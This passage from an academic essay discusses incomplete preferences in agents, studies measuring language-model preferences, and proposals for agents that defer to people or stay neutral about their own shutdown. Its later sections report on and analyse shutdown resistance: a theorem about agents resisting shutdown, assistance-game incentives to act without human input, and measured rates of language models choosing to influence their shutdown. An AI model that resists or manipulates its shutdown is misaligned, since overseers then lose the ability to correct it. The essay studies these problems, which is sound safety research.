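where γ is the discount factor. Each potential along a route is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so all of them cancel except the first and the last. If the potential is 0 where the episode ends, every route from the same starting position s₀ loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), and the best route is still the best.

For example, suppose a hall lies between the start and the coin, γ is 0.9, and only the coin has a reward. Suppose also that the hall has a potential of 5 and every other position has a potential of 0.

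| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to hall | 0 | 4.5 |
| Wait in the hall | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hall to coin | 1 | −4 |

Going straight to the coin earns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with the original rewards and 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9 with the shaped ones. Waiting in the hall forever earns 0 with either. Someone who read the shaped rewards as a list of the agent's preferences would think it likes the hall and dislikes the coin.

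*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Ng and colleagues with proving in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies however the environment works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes other changes that preserve them. One redistributes reward among the possible results of an action without changing the average. If a slippery tile sends the agent left or right with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 2 give the same optimal policies as rewards of 1 and 1. Results that can't occur can have any reward. Another change makes bad actions more or less bad but keeps the best actions best, so the penalty for a wrong turn could be 0.1 or 100.

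Some of these differences are only notational. Potential shaping preserves the best behaviour in every maze, so no experiment on an optimal agent could distinguish the two columns of the table. Abel and Ho view rewards as notation, and on that view both columns can express the same goal, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit can express the same temperature. But a different reward for an impossible result can change behaviour once the designers make that result possible. The coin and the door differ in this way. The agent could never reach a door without a coin during training, so its behaviour in training doesn't show how much it values such a door.

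### Unknown or indeterminate?

The agent's training doesn't settle whether it wants coins or doors, but facts about the agent itself may. It is a particular program that would do something definite in a maze it has never seen. If it would always go to the coin when the coin and the door are in different places, then the coin was its goal all along and the designers didn't know. Abel and Ho describe a similar test for animals, in which experimenters move the water in a maze after a rat has learned where to find it. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it was pursuing a goal and not just following a habit.

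The agent influenced by wall colours is a harder case. Given a full description of any maze, we might be able to calculate where the agent will go. But that wouldn't tell us exactly how many extra steps a coin is worth to it.

*Interpretationism* is the view that an agent has whatever goals the best interpretation of its behavior attributes to it. If several interpretations tie for best, the agent determinately wants something when they all agree that it does. The interpretations play the same role as the sharpenings of a vague word. In the maze, we could say that the coin is worth 3 extra steps to the agent, or 7, or anything in between. These interpretations fit its choices equally well, because each gets the clear cases right and about half of the others. They all agree that the agent prefers the coin to the door when both are equally far away. They disagree about a coin that is 5 steps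 farther than the door, so it is indeterminate whether the agent prefers that coin.

An agent's goal is merely unknown if more tests would show that one interpretation of it is better than the rest. The goal is indeterminate if several interpretations would still be equally good even if we knew every fact about how the agent behaves and works.

It is hard to say what makes an interpretation good. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* points out that for any system with inputs and outputs, there is some goal that can explain it. We could say a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as Daniel Dennett's proposal to ask how useful it is to explain the system in terms of a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Behavioural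 measures depend on prior assumptions about what goals and agents are, and methods that look for goals inside a model depend on what its internal states mean.

This affects the maze agent too. Adding that it likes red walls may predict more of its choices, but only by attributing a rather odd desire to it. The agent may have a precise goal that involves walls if accuracy matters most, but if simplicity matters more, it has an imprecise goal and an arbitrary way of picking. Either way, it prefers the coin when the coin and the door are equally far away. So the need for a standard adds another source of indeterminacy, but it doesn't make every claim about goals arbitrary.

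### Does pursuing a goal require a precise objective?

One argument that such an agent has a determinate goal relies on representation theorems. If an agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, anyone who knows its utility function can predict its choices in situations it has never faced, and predicting choices is much of the reason we talk about goals.

But the theorem assumes completeness as an axiom, so it can't show that every agent with a goal has complete preferences. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) add in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that the real test is whether the underlying values carry over to new cases.

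A partial ranking can predict new choices too. We can predict that the maze agent will take the shorter of two routes to the same coin, walk round a new wall, and ignore a door that is farther away than the coin. We can't predict what it will do when the coin is 5 steps farther than the door. If we assumed it had an exact exchange rate, we would get a prediction for this case, but it would be right only about half the time.

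Philosophers have had a similar debate about human agency. Elson's *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, a chapter in the collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, discusses Raz's contrast between two pictures. On the *rationalist* picture, people normally do what they think they have most reason to do. On the *classical* picture, they choose among several options that reason allows. Raz prefers the classical picture because he thinks incomparable options are common. Only desires could rank nearly all of them, and he denies that desires provide reasons, so the will has to decide when reasons don't settle the choice.

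Chang gives reason a larger role because she thinks people can create new reasons. One of her arguments is that people keep deliberating after concluding that neither option is better. This often seems rational, but it would waste time if the options were exactly equal. She suggests that deliberation must therefore do more than discover existing reasons.

Elson replies that whether to keep deliberating depends on the benefits and drawbacks of doing so, not on whether the options are unranked. He kept comparing travel insurance policies after finding what seemed the best one, partly for reassurance. But it would be silly to deliberate for long between two £1 bunches of bananas, one bigger and the other in slightly better condition, even if they are unranked.

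Elson's own view, *indeterminist rationalism*, keeps the rationalist picture but adds that it is often indeterminate what people have most reason to do. Like Williams, he thinks nobody can fault a person for choosing either of two options when it is indeterminate which is best. Elson thinks people may hesitate over such choices partly because vagueness is puzzling. If you had to pick the shortest tall man in a crowded room, you would probably take some time, though your final choice would be no better than one you could have made immediately.

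Elson also considers the view that all reasons come from desires. Someone buying a house may want space to write and a short commute, but have no exact number of extra commuting minutes they would accept for another square metre. On this view, if the buyer's desires are imprecise, so is what the buyer has most reason to do. The buyer can still reject most houses on the market and choose one of the rest for good reasons.

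Elson presents this as a plausible sketch, not a rigorous defence, and it assumes that unranked options are cases of vagueness. Raz rejects that assumption but also describes people who act for reasons without a complete ranking. He and Elson disagree about what the will contributes, but both treat such people as agents. If they are right about people, it is hard to see why the maze agent would need an exact exchange rate between coins and steps to have a goal.

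### Measuring the preferences of language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how close language models come to having a complete ranking. They asked 23 models to compare pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, usually asked each question ten times, and fitted a utility with a mean and a variance to every outcome.

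More capable models had more coherent preferences. The largest models had cyclic preferences over fewer than 1% of random triples of outcomes. The fitted utilities also predicted the more capable models' other choices better. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop real value systems as they grow.

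*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models that had to start work on whichever task they chose. It also found that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user would not welcome.

Ajayi and colleagues are more sceptical. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and strengthened or weakened one feature of each to make a "ladder" of seven versions. For 100 ladders, they had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent values should choose a better version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the ladder–statement comparisons met this standard at every step. The figures ranged from 10.1% for a model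 with only its initial training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Yet models put two versions from the same ladder in the right order 97.3% of the time.

Among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, reasoning helped more than size:

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

These results conflict less with Mazeika and colleagues' than they seem to. Three random outcomes are often far apart in value, while neighbouring versions on a ladder are close. The ladder test is also very strict, because one changed answer out of 20 can make a whole comparison fail. Ajayi and colleagues fitted the closest steadily rising or falling curve to each set of results, and these curves explained about 93% of the variation on average.

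In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) explain such irregularities by supposing that one model can contain several rankings. They asked seven models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In the dilemmas, one model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every case, the researchers could reject the hypothesis of a single ranking with the same kind of random noise on every item. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.6 for human respondents.

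Unlike a set of sharpenings, a mixture gives each ranking a probability, and the model draws one at random each time it answers. Describing one model's answers about the populations of American cities took about 4.9 rankings. Questions about population have correct answers, so the extra rankings presumably reflect confusion about facts rather than unsettled values.

### Could these tests detect a preferential gap?

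Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could have preferential gaps, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot show one directly. As a rough measure of completeness, they use how confidently a model picks the same option when they vary the question. This is a poor measure because an agent with a complete ranking would not pick confidently between two options it ranks exactly equal, and an agent with a gap might always pick the same option out of habit.

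Mazeika and colleagues' most interesting example is GPT-4o's choice between $3,000 and a car. GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first, but it always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They infer that GPT-4o says "A" when it is indifferent. In support, they show that utilities fit many models' choices better when answers are averaged over both orders, which counts always answering "A" as an even split.

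But a gap would produce the same answers. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,100 over the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders when offered $3,100, it would pass Raz's small-improvement test for a gap. As with human annotators, a full experiment would also have to improve the car.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to read utilities from the models' internal activations. The probes' accuracy is some evidence that the models represent value internally. But they trained the probes on the same forced choices to assign a mean utility to every outcome, so the probes can't reveal a missing comparison between two outcomes either.

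The ladders come closest to Raz's test, but Ajayi and colleagues count a gap in a model's preferences as incoherence. Suppose a model prefers the fifth version on a ladder to the fourth, but ranks neither against some other statement. If it has to choose, it may pick the fourth version over the statement and the statement over the fifth. Ajayi and colleagues would infer that its preferences form a cycle, but it may have no preference between the statement and either version. If gaps caused most of the failures, the failures should occur mainly in the middle of a ladder, between versions that always lose and versions that always win, whereas sensitivity to wording could cause failures anywhere.

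Models were least consistent about personal freedom and religion, where about 40% of comparisons met the standard. For outcomes about life and species, the figure was 68% with reasoning off and 89% with it on. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce contradictions in their training data. We might also expect more unranked options in the first two areas, which could explain the lower consistency there.

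Chawla and colleagues allow for some random answers, because models often refuse to choose or say that they are picking at random. But within each ranking they assume that every pair is equally likely to get a random answer, so their method can't identify which pairs a model leaves unranked.

Other studies exclude gaps by definition. The "completeness index" in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures how likely a model is to choose something on the menu, so a model that always gives the first option gets a perfect score. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a model's judgements about seven moral principles fit a single order, but it considers only orders that rank all seven.

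Wang, the philosopher who wrote about hard choices, objects that studies treating language models as economic decision-makers assume a model either prefers one of two options or is indifferent, and that its choices show which. Wang is discussing studies of traits such as risk aversion, but the objection applies equally to Mazeika and colleagues' fitted utilities. A good fit shows that a complete ranking predicts many of a model's choices, but not that the model's goal settles every comparison.

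Wang also claims that choices alone can never clearly distinguish unranked options from equally good ones or from uncertainty. That seems right about a single choice but too pessimistic about a pattern of choices, because Raz's test can exclude equality. Uncertainty is harder to exclude. GPT-4o may hesitate over the car only because it lacks information about the car's condition. Experimenters could reduce this problem by describing both options fully.

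Experimenters could also let models say that they can't rank the options, but models may not use this answer reliably. In one experiment in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, models were given somebody else's partial ranking and could answer that there was not enough information. This option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise pairs that the ranking left open, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet also chose it for pairs that the ranking settled. If a model gave such an answer about its own preferences, experimenters would need to check it with improved options, as they would for an annotator.

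## Should AI systems be built to leave some choices unranked?

Researchers can look for gaps in a model's preferences after training. Designers could also create such gaps on purpose, for two reasons. First, if a person's values leave two options unranked, a system that acts for that person arguably shouldn't rank them either. Second, an agent that lacks certain preferences may be easier to switch off.

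Wang supports the first reason by imagining that experts in ethics all agree on which values matter, and are certain that no exact weights for them are correct. These experts would also agree that some choices are hard. A system that ranks every pair of options would not match their judgments, even though they are neither uncertain nor divided. Wang adds that if Sartre's student had found his choice easy, we would think something was wrong with him, and we might distrust a machine for the same reason. This argument is weaker. The student's lack of hesitation would suggest that he didn't care about his mother or his country, but it isn't clear what a route planner's would suggest.

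### Learning a goal that may not be there

In an *assistance game*, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) quotes three principles behind this approach from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what these are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

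A machine that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to leave decisions to them. Suppose it has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the person it works for. Carrying out the plan has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows which value is right and can switch the machine off, leaving the decision to her has an expected value of ½(10) + ½(0) = 5, because she will switch it off if the plan is worth −6.

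In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. A machine that cares about human wishes may also object to ignoring a request, whatever the consequences.

Now suppose that 10 and −6 are the plan's values on two sharpenings of the person's goal. She has all the facts but still has no answer, so she picks at random. If the machine knows she will pick at random but still averages the two values, it has a reason to go ahead without her, because acting alone is worth 2 and leaving the decision to her is worth only ½(2) + ½(0) = 1. If it wrongly assumes that she knows the answer, it will let her decide, but it will treat her random picks as evidence of her goal. After enough of them, it will be confident of a precise goal that she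 never had, and will no longer have a reason to ask her.

A machine that kept both sharpenings would not have this incentive to act alone. Acting is worth 10 on one sharpening and −6 on the other, leaving the decision to her is worth 5 and −3, and switching off is worth 0 on both, so no option is better than another on both sharpenings. But the machine would then have no reason to ask her either. If it ought to ask, that must be because the decision is hers to make rather than because she knows the answer.

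In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli and colleagues adapt assistance games to people with several utility functions. They treat shutdown as a special case in which each option has two parts, whether the machine shuts down and what else it does. They require that the person's preferences about each part not depend on the other. That seems demanding, since people often want a machine switched off because of what it is doing. Their simulation of a person with two hidden utility functions supports the learning step but doesn't show that a machine would defer.

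Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object more generally that an assistance game works only if the machine really has the goal of satisfying the user's preferences, and that giving it this goal seems to require solving the whole alignment problem. Dobbe and colleagues add that behaviour is sometimes a poor source of information. People may rarely face the relevant choice, and watching them closely enough to learn from their behaviour may amount to surveillance.

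### Several reward models and a veto

Wang's own proposal is to give an agent several reward models that weigh the same objectives slightly differently. Each model represents one permissible way to trade the objectives off, and the proposal doesn't assume that there is a precise goal to find. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz's jury. The agent acts on a ranking only if all the models agree on it, and otherwise flags the choice as hard. Most ensembles in machine learning instead combine their members' answers by voting or averaging.

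Two models are enough to show how this works in the weights example, where A = (8, 4) and B = (4, 8).

| Choice | Model with w = 0.4 | Model with w = 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B, by 6.4 to 5.6 | A, by 6.4 to 5.6 | hard |
| A+ or A | A+, by 6.1 to 5.6 | A+, by 6.9 to 6.4 | A+ |
| A+ or B | B, by 6.4 to 6.1 | A+, by 6.9 to 5.6 | hard |
| A++ or B | A++, by 6.6 to 6.4 | A++, by 7.4 to 5.6 | A++ |

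The ensemble passes the small-improvement test because both models score A+ above A but still rank A+ and B differently. A larger improvement to A would make both models score it above B. Every model would score two identical options equally, so the agent could also distinguish a hard choice from a tie.

For two options and two criteria, two models with weights at the ends of the range are enough, because if both rank the same option first, so does every weight in between. More options require more models. For example, the compromise C = (6.1, 6.1) is the best of A, B and C only when the weight is close to 0.5, so neither of these two models ranks it first.

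Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual exploration, has not tested it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. Reward models can also disagree for reasons other than a choice being hard. Engineers often use disagreement within an ensemble as a sign that the models lack data, so if each of Wang's models learned its scores separately, a flag might mean only that the case was unfamiliar. Designers could avoid some of this by using the same estimate of safety or cost in every model and varying only the weights, but they would still have to choose the range of weights. The agent will miss hard choices if the range is too narrow and flag easy ones if it is too wide, such as whether to accept 480 extra deaths for a tiny gain in equality between regions.

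### What should happen to a flagged choice?

Wang says that an agent that has flagged a hard choice can hand it to a person, pick arbitrarily, or resolve it. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning any new facts. If Sartre's student deliberated and decided to fight, he would also change who he was, which tossing a coin would not do.

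According to Wang, AI agents can't do this, because no known technology lets them revise their objectives as people revise their ends. Some systems can modify their own reward models, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes. Wang calls this the *resolution problem*, and it would remain even if the ensemble worked perfectly.

It isn't obvious why the origin of the framework matters so much. A designer could let an agent reason about a flagged choice and then narrow its weights within the permissible range until it preferred one option. The agent would have gone from having no preference to having one by deliberating, which is how Wang defines resolution. That would be true even if, as Wang would presumably say, the designer rather than the agent is the real author of the preference.

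Wang doesn't conclude that designers should try to build such agents. An agent that can change its objectives might come to pursue goals that people don't share, and its decisions would be harder to explain. Some trade-offs between values may also be for people to make, however capable the agent is. The main consideration in favour of building them is accountability. Randomising breaks the link between an agent's internal states and its choice, so Wang suggests that an agent could be accountable for a hard choice only if it resolved the choice instead of randomising. One objection is that a person who settles a hard choice by tossing a coin is still responsible for tossing it. Wang also admits that most philosophers doubt that AI agents can be accountable at all.

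Arbitrary picking is fast and takes little effort, and Wang notes that it may be fairer. An agent that always breaks ties the same way could repeatedly favour the same people, whereas a random choice gives each side a chance. Arbitrary picking can still produce bad results if the agent considers each pick in isolation, so an agent that picks at random also needs a rule for series of choices.

### Handing hard choices to people

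In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that designers build machines that detect when options are on a par and leave those choices to people. She thinks it is too late to insist that machines only advise us, since algorithms already determine what news we read and whether we qualify for a mortgage.

Chang argues that this requires a new kind of design, because existing ways of handling uncertainty, incomparability and indeterminacy don't cover parity. In those three cases, she says, the relation between the options always permits the chooser to flip a coin, but it never does when the options are on a par.

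This contrast seems too sharp. A doctor who thinks one treatment is 70% likely to be better than another is uncertain, but shouldn't flip a coin. Williams's cabinet case suggests that tossing a coin can be callous when it is indeterminate which option is better. And Chang thinks people can rationally drift into one of two options on a par, so it is unclear why it would be wrong for them to flip a coin. The stakes may matter more than the relation between the options. Wang thinks a coin is entirely appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but not in the student's case.

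Chang gives a better reason for involving people, which is that their commitments affect what they will value later. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a talk that Chang gave in Oxford in February 2025. Chang said that when you commit to Harry, you make him the best person for you to spend your life with, though he was previously only on a par with Tom and Dick. A machine might correctly predict that you would commit to Harry, but if it acts on that prediction and you never commit, its values will differ from yours.

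The weights example shows how a machine could use a commitment. Suppose a person chooses A over B and commits herself to the first criterion, which narrows her admissible weights from 0.4–0.6 to 0.55–0.6. A is now worth at least 6.2 to her and B at most 5.8, so the machine can choose A for her next time without asking. But the machine has to distinguish a commitment from drift. If she only drifted into A, her weights are unchanged, and narrowing them would rank options that she still leaves unranked. Chang also allows her to withdraw a commitment the next day.

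In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, a profile from February 2026, an interviewer asked Chang roughly why machines shouldn't settle hard choices themselves if neither option is a mistake. She compared such a machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of these choices need be bad, but the child ends up living the parents' version of his or her life. That is a good reason not to delegate a choice of career, but a much weaker reason not to let a car choose between passing slightly closer to a kerb and braking slightly harder, since nobody becomes a different person by choosing one of these.

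Some AI systems can't leave every hard choice to people. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be pointless and dangerous, and that trading systems and some medical and military systems face similar limits. If a car's planner compared ten pairs of paths a second, it would have to ask the driver more than once a second even if only one comparison in eight were hard.

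People can sometimes avoid this problem by settling a policy in advance. The liver study left the policy community to choose between whole allocation rules, so doctors would not have to deliberate over every organ. This works only if the policymakers can foresee the kinds of choices that will arise, and the fixed rule still ranks the patients.

### Whose commitment counts?

A policy for allocating donor livers raises another problem for Chang's proposal. On her account, nobody else has to accept a person's commitment. An official who commits to equality between regions may gain a new reason to prefer one policy, but it isn't clear why that commitment should matter to a patient who will wait longer as a result.

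Dobbe and colleagues focus on this problem and apply Chang's idea of a hard choice to groups. The people a system affects have different interests and amounts of power, so deciding how to weigh the system's objectives is a political matter. They argue that developers and critics of AI tend to respond to vagueness in one of three ways, each resembling a philosophical theory.

| Theory of vagueness | Corresponding view of values | Favoured feedback |
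|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | there is a right ranking, even if nobody knows it yet | learn preferences from behaviour |
| Ontic incomparabilism | no single scheme can represent everyone's values | refuse unsuitable systems |
| Semantic indeterminism | communities draw the boundaries of words such as "fair" differently | check that outcomes are equitable |

In this classification, assistance games belong with epistemicism because they assume that there is a structure of preferences to discover. Someone who compares facial recognition to plutonium is closer to the second view. Researchers who test a system for bias against particular groups usually adopt the third.

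Dobbe and colleagues think each response is incomplete. Learning from behaviour fails when the behaviour is rare or intrusive to observe. Refusing a system may prevent harm, but it doesn't show what a fairer system would be like. Tests for bias still require someone to choose between rival definitions of fairness. Dobbe and colleagues therefore recommend that developers give the people affected ways to object throughout a system's development and use, and treat dissent as a sign that the system's specification may need to change.

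The map is philosophically rather loose, since an epistemicist about baldness can consistently refuse to build facial recognition, and someone who thinks "fair" is vague can still infer people's preferences from their behaviour. But it shows that developers can assume an answer to a philosophical question by choosing a technical method. For example, if they treat disagreement about weights as missing data, they assume that there are correct weights to find.

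This framework also leaves options unranked at a different stage from Wang's. For Dobbe and colleagues, people deliberate about a hard choice in order to make the options technically commensurable, so the finished system may run on fixed weights. The process that sets and revises those weights stays open. This avoids the problem of speed, because nobody has to be consulted while the car is moving, but it doesn't determine what to do when the people affected have all been heard and still disagree.

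### Agents with no preference about how long they run

All these designs are meant to respect gaps in human values. Thornley, by contrast, proposes giving agents a gap that their users may not have. A user who wants a good policy memo would probably prefer a 10-point memo that takes longer to a 7-point memo that takes less time. Thornley wants the agent to have no preference between them if writing the better memo means it shuts down later.

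The reason to leave some choices unranked is safety. Thornley has proved that an agent with complete preferences that also meets some other conditions will try to prevent its shutdown when it prefers what would happen if it kept running, and will try to cause its shutdown when it prefers what would happen if it were shut down. To avoid this, Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. The agent should have preferences between many *trajectories* (everything it does until it is shut down) of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

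This requires a gap in the agent's preferences rather than indifference, because the agent prefers a long trajectory that earns 10 points to a long one that earns 8, but doesn't rank either against a short one that earns 7.

Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. This makes a lack of preference easy to measure, but an agent that always takes the same option out of habit also counts as preferring it.

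### A reward for varying the length

To train such an agent, Thornley and colleagues put it through groups of short rounds in a simulated maze. The maze contains coins and a button that delays shutdown. All the rounds in a group look the same to the agent, and it can't remember what it did in earlier ones. Its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the round number, a is how many times the agent has already chosen a trajectory of this length in the group, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by m gives the best short trajectory and the best long one the same reward, apart from the adjustment for repetition.

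Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in the first round. In the second round, a perfect long trajectory earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, while a perfect short one earns 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.05. Switching would earn more, but the agent doesn't remember which length it chose. If it always goes long, it earns about 1.95 over two rounds. If it chooses each length half the time, it earns about 2.00 on average.

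Thornley and colleagues prove that with more than one round, any policy that maximizes expected reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each length. This is another way an exact reward can train an agent to leave some outcomes unranked.

They measure this behaviour in two ways. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one, 1 if it chooses each half the time, and about 0.74 if it chooses one of them 79% of the time. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects on average, given the length it chose.

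Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in one maze at a time. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in 200 unseen mazes. An updated version of the paper adds results for two language models, both small by current standards. The models chose between descriptions of tasks like the policy memo. In the table, the first number in each pair is the result for agents with an ordinary reward or, for the language models, the result before the new training.

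| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, example maze | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.94 → 0.90 |
| PPO, new mazes | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.74 |
| A2C, new mazes | 0.00 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, new tasks | 0.01 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new tasks | 0.71 → 1.00 | 0.94 → 1.00 |

The new reward made the networks more useful in unfamiliar mazes, although agents with the ordinary reward did better in the mazes they had trained on. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from relying too heavily on details of the training mazes.

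The method doesn't seem to require knowing m exactly. When Thornley and colleagues left m out and varied one coin's value from a tenth to ten times the other's, neutrality stayed above 0.5.

### From mazes to uncertain shutdowns

An agent that chose at random whether to allow its own shutdown would not be very safe. Thornley and colleagues reply that outside a maze, an agent can usually change only the probability of being shut down at a given time, and it must give something up to do so. They want the agent never to make that sacrifice, a property they also call neutrality.

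The updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests this with tasks such as drafting a mayor's speech:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the probabilities alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Make late shutdown more likely | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximises its expected score will change the probabilities, while a neutral model will leave them alone because changing them lowers its score by one point no matter when shutdown comes. Across 500 such prompts, Qwen's average probability of choosing to influence shutdown fell from 0.62 before the new training to 0.30 after it, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. For both models, influencing shutdown was the more likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on fewer than 1% afterwards. Increased randomness alone does not explain the change, since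 Llama's average moved further from an even split. Both models still chose to influence shutdown some of the time.

Gaps in the agent's preferences would not, on their own, lead us to expect it to stop influencing shutdown entirely. Suppose we represent the agent's lack of preference by two sharpenings, one that takes the scores at face value and another that subtracts 10 from every late score. Influencing shutdown scores higher than the alternative on the first (6.5 to 6.0) but lower on the second (−0.5 to 2.0), so the two choices are unranked, and a rule such as maximality permits either.

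Thornley and colleagues need a further condition to rule out influencing shutdown. It says that if an agent lacks a preference between two outcomes, it prefers not to give something up to make one of them more likely. They defend it by arguing that someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it would be foolish, because they could have picked the side they wanted. But in the speech example, the agent can't make late shutdown more likely without giving something up, so making that sacrifice is not foolish in the same way. Thornley and colleagues call their argument plausible but somewhat speculative, and plan to test whether language models satisfy the condition.

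### What does neutrality cost?

Thorstad objects that the measure of usefulness in these experiments misses a loss. In one maze, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before the usual shutdown, or press a button to delay shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent always gets 4 and a perfectly neutral agent gets 3 on average, yet both have a usefulness of 1. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. The loss grows without limit as the value of the later coin rises.

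Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. He fails to consider that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly does as well as it can for each possible length of its life, but ignores its power to affect that length.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They chose it because an agent that always pressed the button would have the preference they are trying to prevent. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful outside mazes, where they would act roughly like agents certain that they couldn't affect when they were shut down. Such an agent could still work hard and prefer to finish sooner. It would do worse mainly on tasks where it ought to give something up for more time, as in the speech example,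 where it loses half a point by being neutral. People could reduce that loss by deciding when to give an agent longer.

It is still unclear whether the gap would last. Thornley and colleagues hope it will be easier to train than good values, because it is simple and trainers can easily see when an agent shuts down. But they have tested it only in mazes and short multiple-choice tasks, and an agent with a gap has no reason of its own to protect it.

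Thorstad also doubts that the loss is necessary, because the arguments that agents will resist shutdown rely on strong assumptions. Thornley's theorem, for example, assumes that an agent cares about tampering with a shutdown button only because of its consequences. An agent that respects human wishes may well care about the tampering itself once somebody has asked it to stop. If designers could rely on such respect, they wouldn't need the gap. But Thornley proposes the gap for agents whose other goals have turned out badly, and they are the least likely to have that respect.
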